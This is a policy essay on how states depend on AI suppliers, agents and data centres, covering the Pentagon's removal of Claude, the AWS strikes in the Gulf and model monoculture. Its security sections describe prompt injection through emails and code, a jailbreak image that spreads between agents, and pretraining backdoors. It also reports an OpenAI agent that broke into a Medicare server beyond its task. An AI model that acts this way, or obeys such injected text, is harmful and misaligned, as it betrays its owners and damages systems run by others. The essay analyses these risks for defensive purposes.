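The best-known European example involves Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. President Trump imposed sanctions on him in February 2025, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. In May the Associated Press, relying on members of the court's staff, reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

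Microsoft denies that it stopped or suspended its services to the court, but acknowledges that it was in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the disconnection of Khan, the sanctioned official. Both statements can be true if the court or Microsoft disconnected Khan to keep everyone else connected. In that case, the threat of sanctions was enough to cut off one official's access, even though Microsoft never cut off the court.

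The practical harm was small because Khan quickly got a new address, but the effect on trust was larger. In October 2025 the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a German state-owned company. European officials who want to reduce their dependence on American technology still cite the case. An AI agent would be harder to replace than a mailbox because it has access to files and other systems, and whoever took over would have to rebuild that access.

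### The Pentagon and Claude

The fullest record of a government replacing an AI supplier comes from the United States. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and versions made for national security work, called Claude Gov, since March 2025. Claude also ran inside the Maven Smart System, the data company Palantir's targeting platform. Späth reports that the system helped planners select over 1,000 targets within 24 hours during the opening strikes on Iran in February 2026.

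Anthropic's contract terms barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or consider using the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without limits. Together, these threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to the country and essential to it.

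Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. He gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to do so, and warned the company of civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during that time. A few days later Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. No American company had received that designation before, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), a law firm's note to contractors.

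Civilian agencies stopped using Claude quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it at once, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week, which suggests they had not depended on it much. Other agencies may have depended on it more. On 2 March, after the order had come, the Department of Health and Human Services told its staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". The agency that looks after the nuclear stockpile told its teams to pause projects that used Claude.

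The Pentagon found it harder to replace its supplier. Stone (2026, *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*) reported in April that generals and combatant commands were calling small defence AI companies. On 11 September, after the six months had ended, Vincent (2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*) reported that a fast-tracked migration was still under way. The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by 5 October, according to a Korean account of a BBC report (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*). It had planned to finish by the end of August but ran late because so many systems used Claude. Google, xAI and OpenAI took over the work.

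The Pentagon needed just over seven months to replace Claude, even though it is one of the richest buyers in the world, had several willing replacements, and had a supplier under orders to keep serving it. By Späth's account, the American air campaign against Iran hit 13,000 targets in 38 days. Had Claude disappeared from the targeting system on the first day, the campaign would have ended long before the Pentagon finished replacing it. Planners would have coped with other software and many more people, but at a slower pace.

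The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not disable or alter its model during a war, rejecting the Pentagon's argument, in its memorandum justifying the ban, that the company might do so. Once a Claude Gov model is installed, Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts, change the model or shut it down. Only the contract prohibited using it for surveillance and autonomous weapons. To change anything, the company would have to train a new model, which cloud providers and the Pentagon would test before using it. The government no longer disputes this. On 27 August the court ruled that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

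The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result through a separate legal route. In April, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), it refused the company's emergency request to pause the ban. The judges weighed a contained financial loss to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation two to one. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority's view that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, argued in November that the full court would probably rehear the case.

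The courts disagree on the law, but their views of the technology are easier to reconcile. A supplier that cannot alter or disable an installed model still decides how the next one is trained and whether to sell it. A customer with an installed copy is therefore protected from a sudden cut-off but could still fall behind without newer models. The administration seems to have felt this pressure itself. In April, weeks after the ban, senior White House officials were discussing with Anthropic how to work together on Mythos, the company's new model with strong cybersecurity skills, and according to news reports the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it.

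Most customers do not have the Pentagon's arrangement. The ordinary commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can intervene during use. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that this version refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic fixed the problem, and nobody suggested bad faith, but the agency had to rely on the company for the fix. A foreign ministry using the commercial service would depend on Anthropic in the same way, with less claim on the company's attention.

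A foreign ministry would also lack the power that Washington used to coerce its supplier in this dispute. American officials can threaten Anthropic with fines, prosecution and the loss of other customers because it is an American company. The UAE could cancel a contract with an American company, but it could not order the company to keep its agents running for six months.

### Substitutes, and the price of using leverage

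Open-weight models are the strongest check on model suppliers. Their developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download and run, and nobody can recall a copy once a user has it. Späth compares the way these models catch up with the best closed ones to a rubber band, and thinks it is the main thing keeping advanced AI within reach of smaller states. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

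For an office that settles claims, a model three months behind the best is good enough, since its agents did the same job with older models last year. The lag matters more where a rival's models set the standard. Epoch AI (October 2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a larger lag in cybersecurity, where a defender half a year behind an attacker may be at a serious disadvantage. The lag may also grow if American companies learn to prevent distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's outputs. Chinese developers have trained partly on the outputs of American models, and three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing so on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web (September 2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*.

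An open-weight model also needs chips and people who can run it. A ministry that rents computing from an American cloud provider gains little by switching to a Chinese model, because the provider can still close the account. If the ministry runs the model on its own machines, the only supplier that can still hurt it is the one selling the next generation of chips, and that pressure takes years to work. This makes the ministry less vulnerable, but only if it has the machines and a tested model before a dispute begins. Moving and checking systems probably took most of the seven months the Pentagon needed, since finding another capable model was easy.

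Using leverage also hurts the country that uses it. The International Criminal Court dropped Microsoft's software, and Chinese developers switched to Chinese models. Chip controls have given Chinese companies a reason to buy from domestic suppliers, and a rule from late 2025 requires Chinese chipmakers to use at least 50% domestic equipment when they add capacity. TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (December 2026) that the Chinese lab DeepSeek already runs a substantial share of one model's live traffic on Huawei's chips. Allies are hedging too. Japan has put more than 16 billion dollars of public money into the chipmaker Rapidus, and Germany is subsidising a TSMC factory in Dresden.

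These costs restrain governments less when another country bears part of them, as often happens. China was ASML's largest market in 2025, so when the US government presses the Dutch government to refuse an export licence, a Dutch company loses much of the revenue. The costs also build up slowly, whereas a threat to cut off supply can win a concession at once. Farrell and Newman argue that hubs resist change over the short to medium term. A government facing an urgent dispute may therefore accept that its companies' customers will have built alternatives in ten years.

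Rapid adoption gives a country more to lose if a supplier cuts it off, but it also makes the country a more valuable customer, which the supplier will lobby to keep. For a small country, the first effect is probably much stronger. Even if the UAE's government bought every service Microsoft sells, losing that business would barely reduce the company's revenue, whereas a cut-off could stop a ministry from working.

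## Compromised agents and flaws shared by many users

A rival that controls none of a country's suppliers can still hack its AI agents. An intruder could stop the agents, but may gain more by leaving them running and changing what they do. A ministry would notice at once if its agents stopped, but might not find out for weeks that they were approving the wrong payments.

### How an intruder turns an agent against its owner

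The attack most specific to agents is prompt injection, which uses hostile text. A language model receives its owner's orders and the material it works on as one stream of text, and nothing reliably separates the two. If an email contains a sentence worded as an order, an agent that reads the mail may carry it out. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies give the example of a phishing email that causes a mail-monitoring agent to download malware. The intruder needs no password, because the agent fetches the hostile text in the course of its work.

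Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, had agents from Anthropic and OpenAI check untrusted software for security problems, a use that vendors advertise. Text in the software led the agents to run an attacker's code on the user's machine, and the built-in safeguards did not prevent it. Milanov and Khlaaf conclude that nobody can fix the weakness within the model, and that organisations should keep agents out of cyber defence, national security and critical infrastructure.

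They are probably right about current models, but their conclusion is too sweeping. An agent that reads hostile text can do little harm if it cannot run code, send money or pass its output to something that can. They reply that people who approve an agent's actions get tired and click yes. That is a fair objection to relying on approval, but not to removing the agent's powers. Hayum and colleagues suggest another limit, fixing the agent's steps in advance so that nothing it reads later can change the plan. That gives up some of the flexibility that made the agent attractive.

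Ordinary software once had a similar flaw. Attackers typed database commands into web forms, and the database ran them. Programmers can now reliably prevent this by sending the command and the user's data separately, so that the database never treats data as a command. Nobody has found an equivalent fix for language models.

Hostile material, including images, can also pass from one agent to another. Hayum and colleagues cite a simulation, called Agent Smith, in which researchers planted a doctored image in the memory of one agent in a network of a million. The image was a jailbreak, an input that makes a model ignore its safety training. The agents then interacted in random pairs, and the attack compromised all of them within 27 to 31 rounds. Real agents do not mix so freely, and they do not all run on the same software.

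Excessive permissions increase the damage an attacker can do. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a company lets an agent that installs security patches write to any file. A malicious employee outside the IT department asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, using rights the employee doesn't have, and the company loses its record of who has been on the network. An ordinary patch installer might have the same excessive rights, but it could not delete the logs on request unless a programmer had written that function. An agent can try anything its permissions allow, so rights that nobody meant it to use become dangerous. The long-standing remedy is to give each program only the rights it needs and check them at every request.

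An intruder can also tamper with something the agent relies on, such as a reference document, a tool or the model itself. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a company adds an outside scheduling component to its customer support agent. An intruder compromises the component and uses the agent to reach account functions, because the system checked permissions only once, at start-up. The intruder then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Keeping those agents on separate systems would have stopped the intruder at the support agent.

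An analyst can find code that someone has added to ordinary software by comparing the software with a clean copy. But an altered manual contains no code, and a wrong limit for a power line looks just like a right one. Owners can reduce the damage by checking where each component came from and keeping older versions to return to.

Stolen credentials are the most familiar problem. Agents identify themselves to other systems with secret keys or tokens, and an intruder who copies one can act as the agent without manipulating the model. Organisations make this easier when they leave keys unchanged for months or share one key among several agents. Short-lived keys limit the damage, as they do for human accounts, but misuse is harder to detect with agents. An agent may open 10,000 files at three in the morning every night, which would look suspicious from a clerk's account. Identity checks between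 agents are also limited. Google's Agent2Agent protocol protects the channel between two agents, but Hayum and colleagues point out that it doesn't verify who built the other agent or which model it runs on.

### What the Five Eyes agencies advise

The scenarios above come from the guidance that six cyber agencies from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, published at the start of May 2026. The agencies group the risks under five headings:

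- Privilege: an agent has more access than it needs, so one compromise does more damage.
- Design and configuration: the system has weak foundations, such as unvetted components or poor separation between agents.
- Behaviour: an agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended. Told to maximise a server's uptime, it might disable security updates because they require a restart.
- Structure: agents and tools depend on each other, so a small planning error can overload the system, and agents may then accept results that other agents have made up.
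- Accountability: when several agents contribute to a decision, scattered logs make it hard to find out which one went wrong.

The agencies present accountability mainly as a matter of audit and compliance, but it also matters in a crisis. A government that cannot tell whether its payment agents failed or a rival sabotaged them may hesitate to act, or act against the wrong country.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad access. Until security practices mature, they say, organisations should plan by "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". Governments are already doing more than this advice would allow. The Pentagon, for example, is working on agents for battle management. The NSA (2026), which is part of the Pentagon and one of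 the six agencies behind the guidance, urged defence users of agents to adopt it.

The agencies illustrate the risks with invented scenarios and do not estimate how often such incidents happen. Their guidance is good evidence of what security specialists worry about but weak evidence of how much adopters lose.

### The Medicare portal breach

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent hacked into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without an intruder directing it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, had been assigned to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then found a way to make the Medicare statistics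 portal's server run instructions sent through the public interface.

The effects were small. The agent read parts of the server's program files and settings, listed other files, and wrote a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records, taken passwords, deleted data or left itself a way back in. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that the government closed the portal and moved its data to more secure systems. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the information "not particularly sensitive" and stressed that nobody had asked the agent to break in.

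Australia's own use of agents played no part in the breach. The same thing could have happened to a country that had never adopted them, so it does not show that adopters are more exposed. It is better evidence that agents can exceed their instructions and that their owners can be slow to notice. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs, but told the Australian government only on 10 September, in an email to a general address. Staff first saw the email the next day and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. Australian agencies had not detected the intrusion in the 83 days before the email, and a hostile intruder would have given them no such warning.

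### Poisoned training data

Tampering can begin before anyone has built the agent. Developers train language models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker who gets documents into this training text may be able to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Earlier researchers assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed share of the text, such as a thousandth, which would be an impractical amount for a large model.

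In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether training larger models on more text makes them harder to poison. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns), giving the larger models more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to plant a backdoor. The backdoor failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every model size. For the largest models, 250 documents were only 0.00016 per cent of the text. If this pattern holds, building a bigger model on more data does not make it harder to poison.

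The experiment was much simpler than real sabotage. The trigger only made the model produce gibberish, which a user would notice at once. The largest model tested was far smaller than the leading ones. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They did find that more training on clean text weakened a similar backdoor.

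A newer experiment covers part of that gap. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then turned them into agents using only clean data. The backdoor survived, so the agents ran an attacker's command when they met the trigger and almost never otherwise. Tests of their general ability showed nothing wrong. Larger models were more susceptible. But in the main experiments the poison made up a thousandth of the text, or 100 million of 100 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process), compared with about 420,000 tokens in the earlier study's 250 documents. Some effect remained at much lower rates, but these results don't show that 250 documents could make a leading model's agents sabotage a power grid.

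*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports the opposite effect of model size. The study used posts in public discussions to make models favour one name over another. After later training, models with 65 million parameters kept about 40 per cent of the shift, and those with 709 million or more kept less than 15 per cent. The two results may be compatible, because a general preference shows up in ordinary answers, where later training can correct it, while a backdoor stays dormant until its trigger appears.

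Poisoning is hard for a rival to use in a planned crisis. The rival has to plant the text long before it needs the effect, without knowing which documents the developer will keep or which model its target will buy. Poisoning is still attractive because a single success could reach everyone who uses the model.

### Common-cause failure

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several systems fail together because they share a component or a flaw. For example, a flood can disable both of a power station's pumps if they are in the same basement.

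Suppose 20 utilities each have a 1 per cent chance every year of having their agents compromised. If the risks are independent, the chance that exactly ten utilities have their agents compromised in the same year is 184,756 × 0.01¹⁰ × 0.99¹⁰, where 184,756 is the number of ways to choose ten utilities out of 20. That is about 2 in 10¹⁵, which is too small to plan for.

Now suppose a tenth of each utility's risk comes from a model that all 20 use. Each still has a 1 per cent chance of failure, 0.9 per cent from its own weaknesses and 0.1 per cent from the model. But a flaw in the model hits all of them, so the chance that all 20 fail together is about 0.1 per cent, or 1 in 1,000.

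| Failures in a year | Independent risks | A tenth of the risk shared |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.8% | 83.4% |
| One | 16.5% | 15.1% |
| Two to nine | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Ten or more | About 2 in 10¹⁵ | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Expected number | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The expected number of failures is the same in both cases, and the utilities that share a model have slightly more years without any. A regulator reading ten years of incident reports would probably see no difference between the two cases. Only an analysis of what the utilities have in common would reveal the danger.

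Reliability engineers call the shared portion of the risk the beta factor. Even if only a hundredth of each utility's risk came from the model, the chance that all 20 would fail together would still be 1 in 10,000. However, utilities that use the same model do not necessarily have the same weaknesses. Text that hijacks one utility's agent may do nothing at another that gives its agent fewer permissions. Thapa and colleagues warn that a compromise anywhere in the AI supply chain can create a common risk for otherwise unconnected organisations. Utilities with different models could therefore also share a flaw.

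In the calculation, compromise is a matter of chance, but a rival chooses when to act. It would have to find 20 ways into 20 separate systems and keep them all hidden until it needed them, but it might need only one way into a shared system. It could probably use that flaw only once, because an attack on all 20 utilities would reveal it and the supplier would start fixing it.

### How alike different models are

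Utilities could reduce the shared risk by buying different models, if those models fail in different ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. An organisation that picks the two most accurate models may therefore get less variety than it expects.

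Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers, each of which interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent would get no interview anywhere. When each employer ranked them with a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Part of that gap does not reflect flaws in the models, since an unsuitable applicant should do badly everywhere.

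Two newer studies found strong overlap between AI models' forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts of 568 events by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different companies. The models' errors had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Some of this correlation may come from questions whose answers were already in the training data.

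*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that errors made by copies of the same model had a correlation of 0.68. In general, n forecasters with correlation ρ are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4. A market of ten such agents got 67.6 per cent of questions right, while a single agent got 70.2 per cent. This weakens the Five Eyes agencies' recommendation that redundant agents check each other's work, because the check adds little if they all run on the same model.

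*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that such figures depend on what counts as independence. Suppose two models each get 80 per cent of questions right. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 64 per cent and both wrong on 4 per cent, so they would match on 68 per cent. But suppose 60 per cent of the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and each has an independent 50 per cent chance on the rest. Each model still gets 80 per cent right, but they now match on 80 per cent. The extra 12 points arise only because some questions are harder than others.

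This objection matters less for a utility, which would suffer if two models failed on the same hard case, whatever the reason. A bigger limitation is that the studies measure mistakes on ordinary questions, not whether the same hostile text works on both models, which is what matters to an attacker. In 2023 the computer scientist Andy Zou and colleagues found that text developed to make open models ignore their safety training often worked on models from OpenAI and Google too, though rarely on Anthropic's. Those models are now old. Both studies of overlap and studies of attacks suggest that a second supplier helps, but by less than it would if the risks were independent.

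### The monoculture debate

Security specialists debated this problem with operating systems more than twenty years ago. In *CyberInsecurity* (2003), Dan Geer, Bruce Schneier and five other experts argued that Microsoft's dominance had made the world's computers a monoculture, like a region that plants a single crop. Because most machines ran the same software, one worm could disable most of them. The experts wanted governments to require more variety, for example by barring any operating system from running on more than half of the computers in a critical industry.

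Using a mix of AI models should be cheaper than using a mix of operating systems was in 2003, since an office can move an agent to another model more easily than it could replace Windows. It may also give less protection, because leading models seem to have more in common than rival operating systems did.

Supporters of shared systems reply that one supplier can afford a large security team and fix a flaw for everyone at once. A small utility that runs its own model with two security staff may be an easier target than one that rents a well-protected service. The UAE's shared FedAI platform could benefit in this way, though it would also give the ministries a common component.

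Whether this reply succeeds for the 20 utilities depends on how much worse a simultaneous failure is than 20 separate ones. Suppose that moving to a shared, better-defended service cuts each utility's own annual risk of failure from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent but adds a 0.1 per cent risk that all 20 fail at once. The expected number of failures falls from 0.2 a year to 0.06. If 20 failures at once do 20 times the harm of one, the utilities should clearly share. But a utility in trouble usually borrows engineers and power from its neighbours, which it cannot do if they have all failed. If one failure does 1 unit of harm and a simultaneous failure of all 20 does C units, the expected harm is 0.2 units a year with separate systems and 0.04 + 0.001 × C with the shared one. These are equal when C is 160, so sharing is better unless a simultaneous failure is more than eight times as bad as 20 separate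 ones. It probably isn't if the failure only delays permits, but it could well be if the failure cuts off electricity in winter.

Patching everyone at once also has risks and limits. An update sent to all users can spread a fault, as one from the security company CrowdStrike did in July 2024. A supplier can quickly repair the software around a model, but it is harder to remove a weakness in the model itself and to confirm that it is gone. When a customer runs its own copy of a model, as the Pentagon did with Claude Gov, the supplier cannot reach it to switch it off or fix it overnight. This protects the customer against a hostile supplier but leaves it somewhat less protected against intruders.

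Whether using different models reduces risk also depends on how they are arranged. If 20 utilities use different models, a flaw in one model leaves most of them running. But if one office passes each case through three different models, and an intruder needs to corrupt only one of them, the variety raises the risk. If each model has a 1 per cent risk of being corrupted, the office's risk is about 3 per cent.

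No single buyer has much reason to choose a different model just to add variety. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a 2021 result by the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, who showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than if everyone used their own, noisier judgement. A utility that picks the most accurate model gets the full benefit of its accuracy, while customers bear most of the harm if all 20 utilities fail together. Sensible individual purchases can therefore create an unintended shared weakness, and the faster utilities buy, the less time a regulator has to notice that all 20 have chosen the same model.

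## Physical attacks on data centres and power

Damage to the data centre where a shared model runs can disable many users at once, as can a flaw in the model itself. The model behind an AI agent usually runs on specialised chips in a data centre, often in a different country from the user. At each step, the agent's software sends text to those chips and waits for a reply. A rack of Nvidia's recent AI chips draws about 120 kilowatts, more than ten times as much as a typical rack of ordinary servers, and nearly all of that power turns into heat. The data centre therefore needs a large electricity supply, cooling equipment and data cables.

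Much of a data centre's cooling equipment stands outdoors. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, who points out that knocking out some of the chillers can take a data centre fully offline. An AI model is much easier to protect because its owner can copy the file elsewhere. An attack destroys computing capacity and any records that customers stored only in that building.

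### How cloud companies plan for failure

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, has 39 regions around the world, including one each in the UAE, Bahrain and Israel. Each region has at least three availability zones, which are groups of one or more data centres with their own power, cooling and network connections. According to AWS's *Availability Zones*, the zones in a region are up to about 100 kilometres apart. A flood is unlikely to reach two of them, but they are close enough for a database to save each change in two zones before confirming it. A signal takes about a millisecond to cross 100 kilometres of optical fibre and return. A round trip from Dubai to Frankfurt takes about 50 milliseconds even along a straight cable, and waiting that long to confirm each change would slow a busy payment system.

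AWS designs its availability zones so that power cuts, water problems, broken cables, earthquakes, fires, tornadoes and floods do not affect several at once, but its list does not include war. Distance between zones helps against natural hazards because each covers a limited area, but does little against an enemy who chooses the targets and has drones that can fly more than 1,000 kilometres.

Spare capacity has the same limit. Suppose a region has three zones, each 60 per cent full. If one fails, the other two can take over its work by running at 90 per cent. If two fail, the third would need to run at 180 per cent. To survive the loss of two zones, the company would have to keep every zone at least two-thirds empty, and customers would have to pay for the idle machines.

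### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

In late February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, which retaliated against Gulf states that host American bases. On 1 March, drones struck two AWS data centres in the UAE, and another drone landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it. The Uptime Institute, a data centre research body, called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of AWS's size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. For the first day, Amazon said only that "objects" had caused "sparks and fire".

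According to Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a copy of the company's public status messages, the strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from firefighting caused further damage. Two of the UAE region's three zones were badly impaired. The third kept working, but some services there had problems because they relied on the other two. S3, which stores files, and DynamoDB, a database, were among the worst affected, and many other AWS services need one or both. AWS engineers had to change the software so that S3 could run on the remaining equipment. A few days after the strikes, S3 was handling new files better but still could not reliably retrieve files saved earlier, according to EnterpriseAM's *AWS signals its Mideast services aren’t coming back online soon*.

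The outage affected the public through companies that rented AWS machines. It caused failures or slowdowns at the ride and delivery company Careem, the food delivery company Talabat, the payment companies Hubpay and Alaan, and the trading app Sarwa. Several of the UAE's largest banks also had trouble, including First Abu Dhabi Bank, Emirates NBD and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank.

The evidence on the banks is weaker than many accounts suggest. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's mobile app was down for 48 hours and its contact centre was also disrupted, but its branches, cash machines, web banking and corporate platforms kept working. Khan (2026) reported in *ADCB restores digital banking services after 48-hour disruption* that the bank gave no cause and that any link to the AWS fire was unclear. The timing makes a link likely. Even so, customers lost the most convenient way to reach their money but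 kept several others, so the bank had considerable fallback capacity.

Most of the companies recovered by moving their systems out of the region. AWS urged customers to restore from backups in Europe, the United States or Asia, and within a few days Careem, Talabat, Hubpay, Alaan and Sarwa were running again. EnterpriseAM, a business news publisher, moved its website and restored the missing material by hand from copies on its local systems.

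Some organisations could not legally do this. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, explains that data residency laws require many government agencies, banks and hospitals to keep their data inside the country. Those whose only usable copy was in the damaged region had to wait. Governments often adopt such laws to protect themselves from foreign suppliers and courts, but in this case the laws increased the harm from a missile strike.

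### How long the damage lasted

On 3 March the Associated Press reported that the strikes appeared to have caused only "localized and limited disruption" (Chan, 2026, *Iran's revenge*) compared with earlier AWS software faults, which had disrupted websites all over the world. The disruption has stayed local, but the damage has proved more serious than the report suggested.

Drone activity disrupted AWS's Bahrain region again on 23 March. Iran struck an AWS facility there again on 1 April, and the loss of a second zone that month took the whole region offline. On 30 April Amazon said repairs in the UAE would take several more months. Its status page still listed 37 services there as disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026).

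*Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that on 15 September AWS gave up on restoring data that customers had stored only in the Bahrain region or only in one of the three UAE zones. The company was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

AWS says that most customers had moved before the losses became permanent. It has an interest in saying so, but the quick return of the delivery and payment apps supports the claim. The buildings were out of use for more than six months, but many of the services they had hosted were back within a week. Customers without copies lost their data for good, while those with copies abroad were, in Keohane and Nye's terms, sensitive to the strikes but not very vulnerable.

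Bahrain's government may have had the most to lose. DefenseScoop, an American defence technology news site, found AWS publications suggesting that Bahrain had moved about 85 per cent of its government data to the AWS region there. AWS did not name the customers who lost data in September. If the ministries kept copies elsewhere, they had to make a difficult move. If they did not, Bahrain permanently lost public records because of its rapid adoption of cloud services.

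### What the strikes meant for AI

The strikes are a poor test of what happens to a leading AI adopter under attack, although the UAE led the world in AI use when the drones hit. The services known to have failed were mostly ordinary apps, databases and websites, and the government announced its plan for agents only in April, several weeks after the first strikes. Microsoft's estimate of AI use in the country rose in the second quarter, so most people could evidently still reach their chatbots, which probably ran elsewhere.

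A country that had embedded agents might have found it harder to move its services. Moving an office's website to Frankfurt takes a few ordinary servers, which are easy to rent, but moving agents takes AI chips, which are scarce. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) quotes Justin Copie, who heads a company that works with AWS, on how little spare capacity there is for running AI models. Copie has a commercial interest in more data centres, but his description fits a market in which companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres.

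Suppose a supplier has a million AI chips outside the damaged region and 95 per cent of them are busy. That leaves 50,000 free. If customers in the region were using 80,000, moving their agents would leave them 30,000 short. Someone would then have to decide whose agents ran first, and a small foreign ministry might not get priority.

Distance itself would be a minor problem. If an agent queries a distant database 50 times and each query takes an extra tenth of a second, its task takes five seconds longer. That delay would be too long for an app that has to respond instantly but would hardly matter to an agent that spends ten minutes on a claim.

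Military AI gave Iran a reason for the attack. Claude, which the American military was using in the war, runs on AWS. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they targeted the Bahrain site because AWS hosted American military work there. AWS declined to comment. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, told DefenseScoop that classified and sensitive government work stays in the United States, but that some contractor and non-operational data may have been affected. Nobody has publicly established whether the strikes interrupted any military AI. Any interruption did not stop the American air campaign, which continued for another five weeks.

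The harm to civilians is much clearer. Drivers, shoppers and bank customers suffered because their apps shared a cloud provider with a foreign army, or because Iran thought they did. A country that hosts an ally's AI computing therefore inherits some of the ally's enemies, even if its own offices are slow to adopt agents.

### Where the computing is

AI computing is concentrated in a few countries. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters it tracked, and China about 15 per cent. These shares are rough because the data covered only a minority of the world's AI chips and Chinese companies disclose little. Computing is also clustered within countries. The International Energy Agency reported in 2025 that nearly half of American data centre capacity was in five areas. The best known of these is Northern Virginia.

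The United States has hundreds of large data centres, and few enemies could reach them with drones launched from their own territory. A strike on several would also be an attack on a nuclear power. An enemy would do better with sabotage or a cyberattack, so physical attack adds less to American vulnerability than the clustering of sites might suggest. China is similarly large, but Taiwanese or American missiles could reach its coastal cities in a war.

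The Gulf states have more data centres than they used to, all within range of Iran. Christian counts 18 cloud regions opened in the Middle East since 2018. According to Morales in *Iranian missile blitz takes down AWS data centers in Bahrain and Dubai*, Iran also struck a data centre belonging to Oracle, another American supplier, in early April. Splitting work between two companies in the same city protects a ministry from a supplier's decision, but not from an attack by a nearby enemy.

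The largest new projects would concentrate computing further. The UAE plans a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and OpenAI is expected to take a fifth of it. By September OpenAI had not signed a lease, and the government was considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Building underground would protect the chips, but the cooling system would still have to release heat above ground.

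Singapore has even less room. It is only about 50 kilometres across, so spreading sites within it does little to protect them from a military attack. But its geography makes it strategically vulnerable only if a rival is willing to strike, and it has no enemy like Iran nearby.

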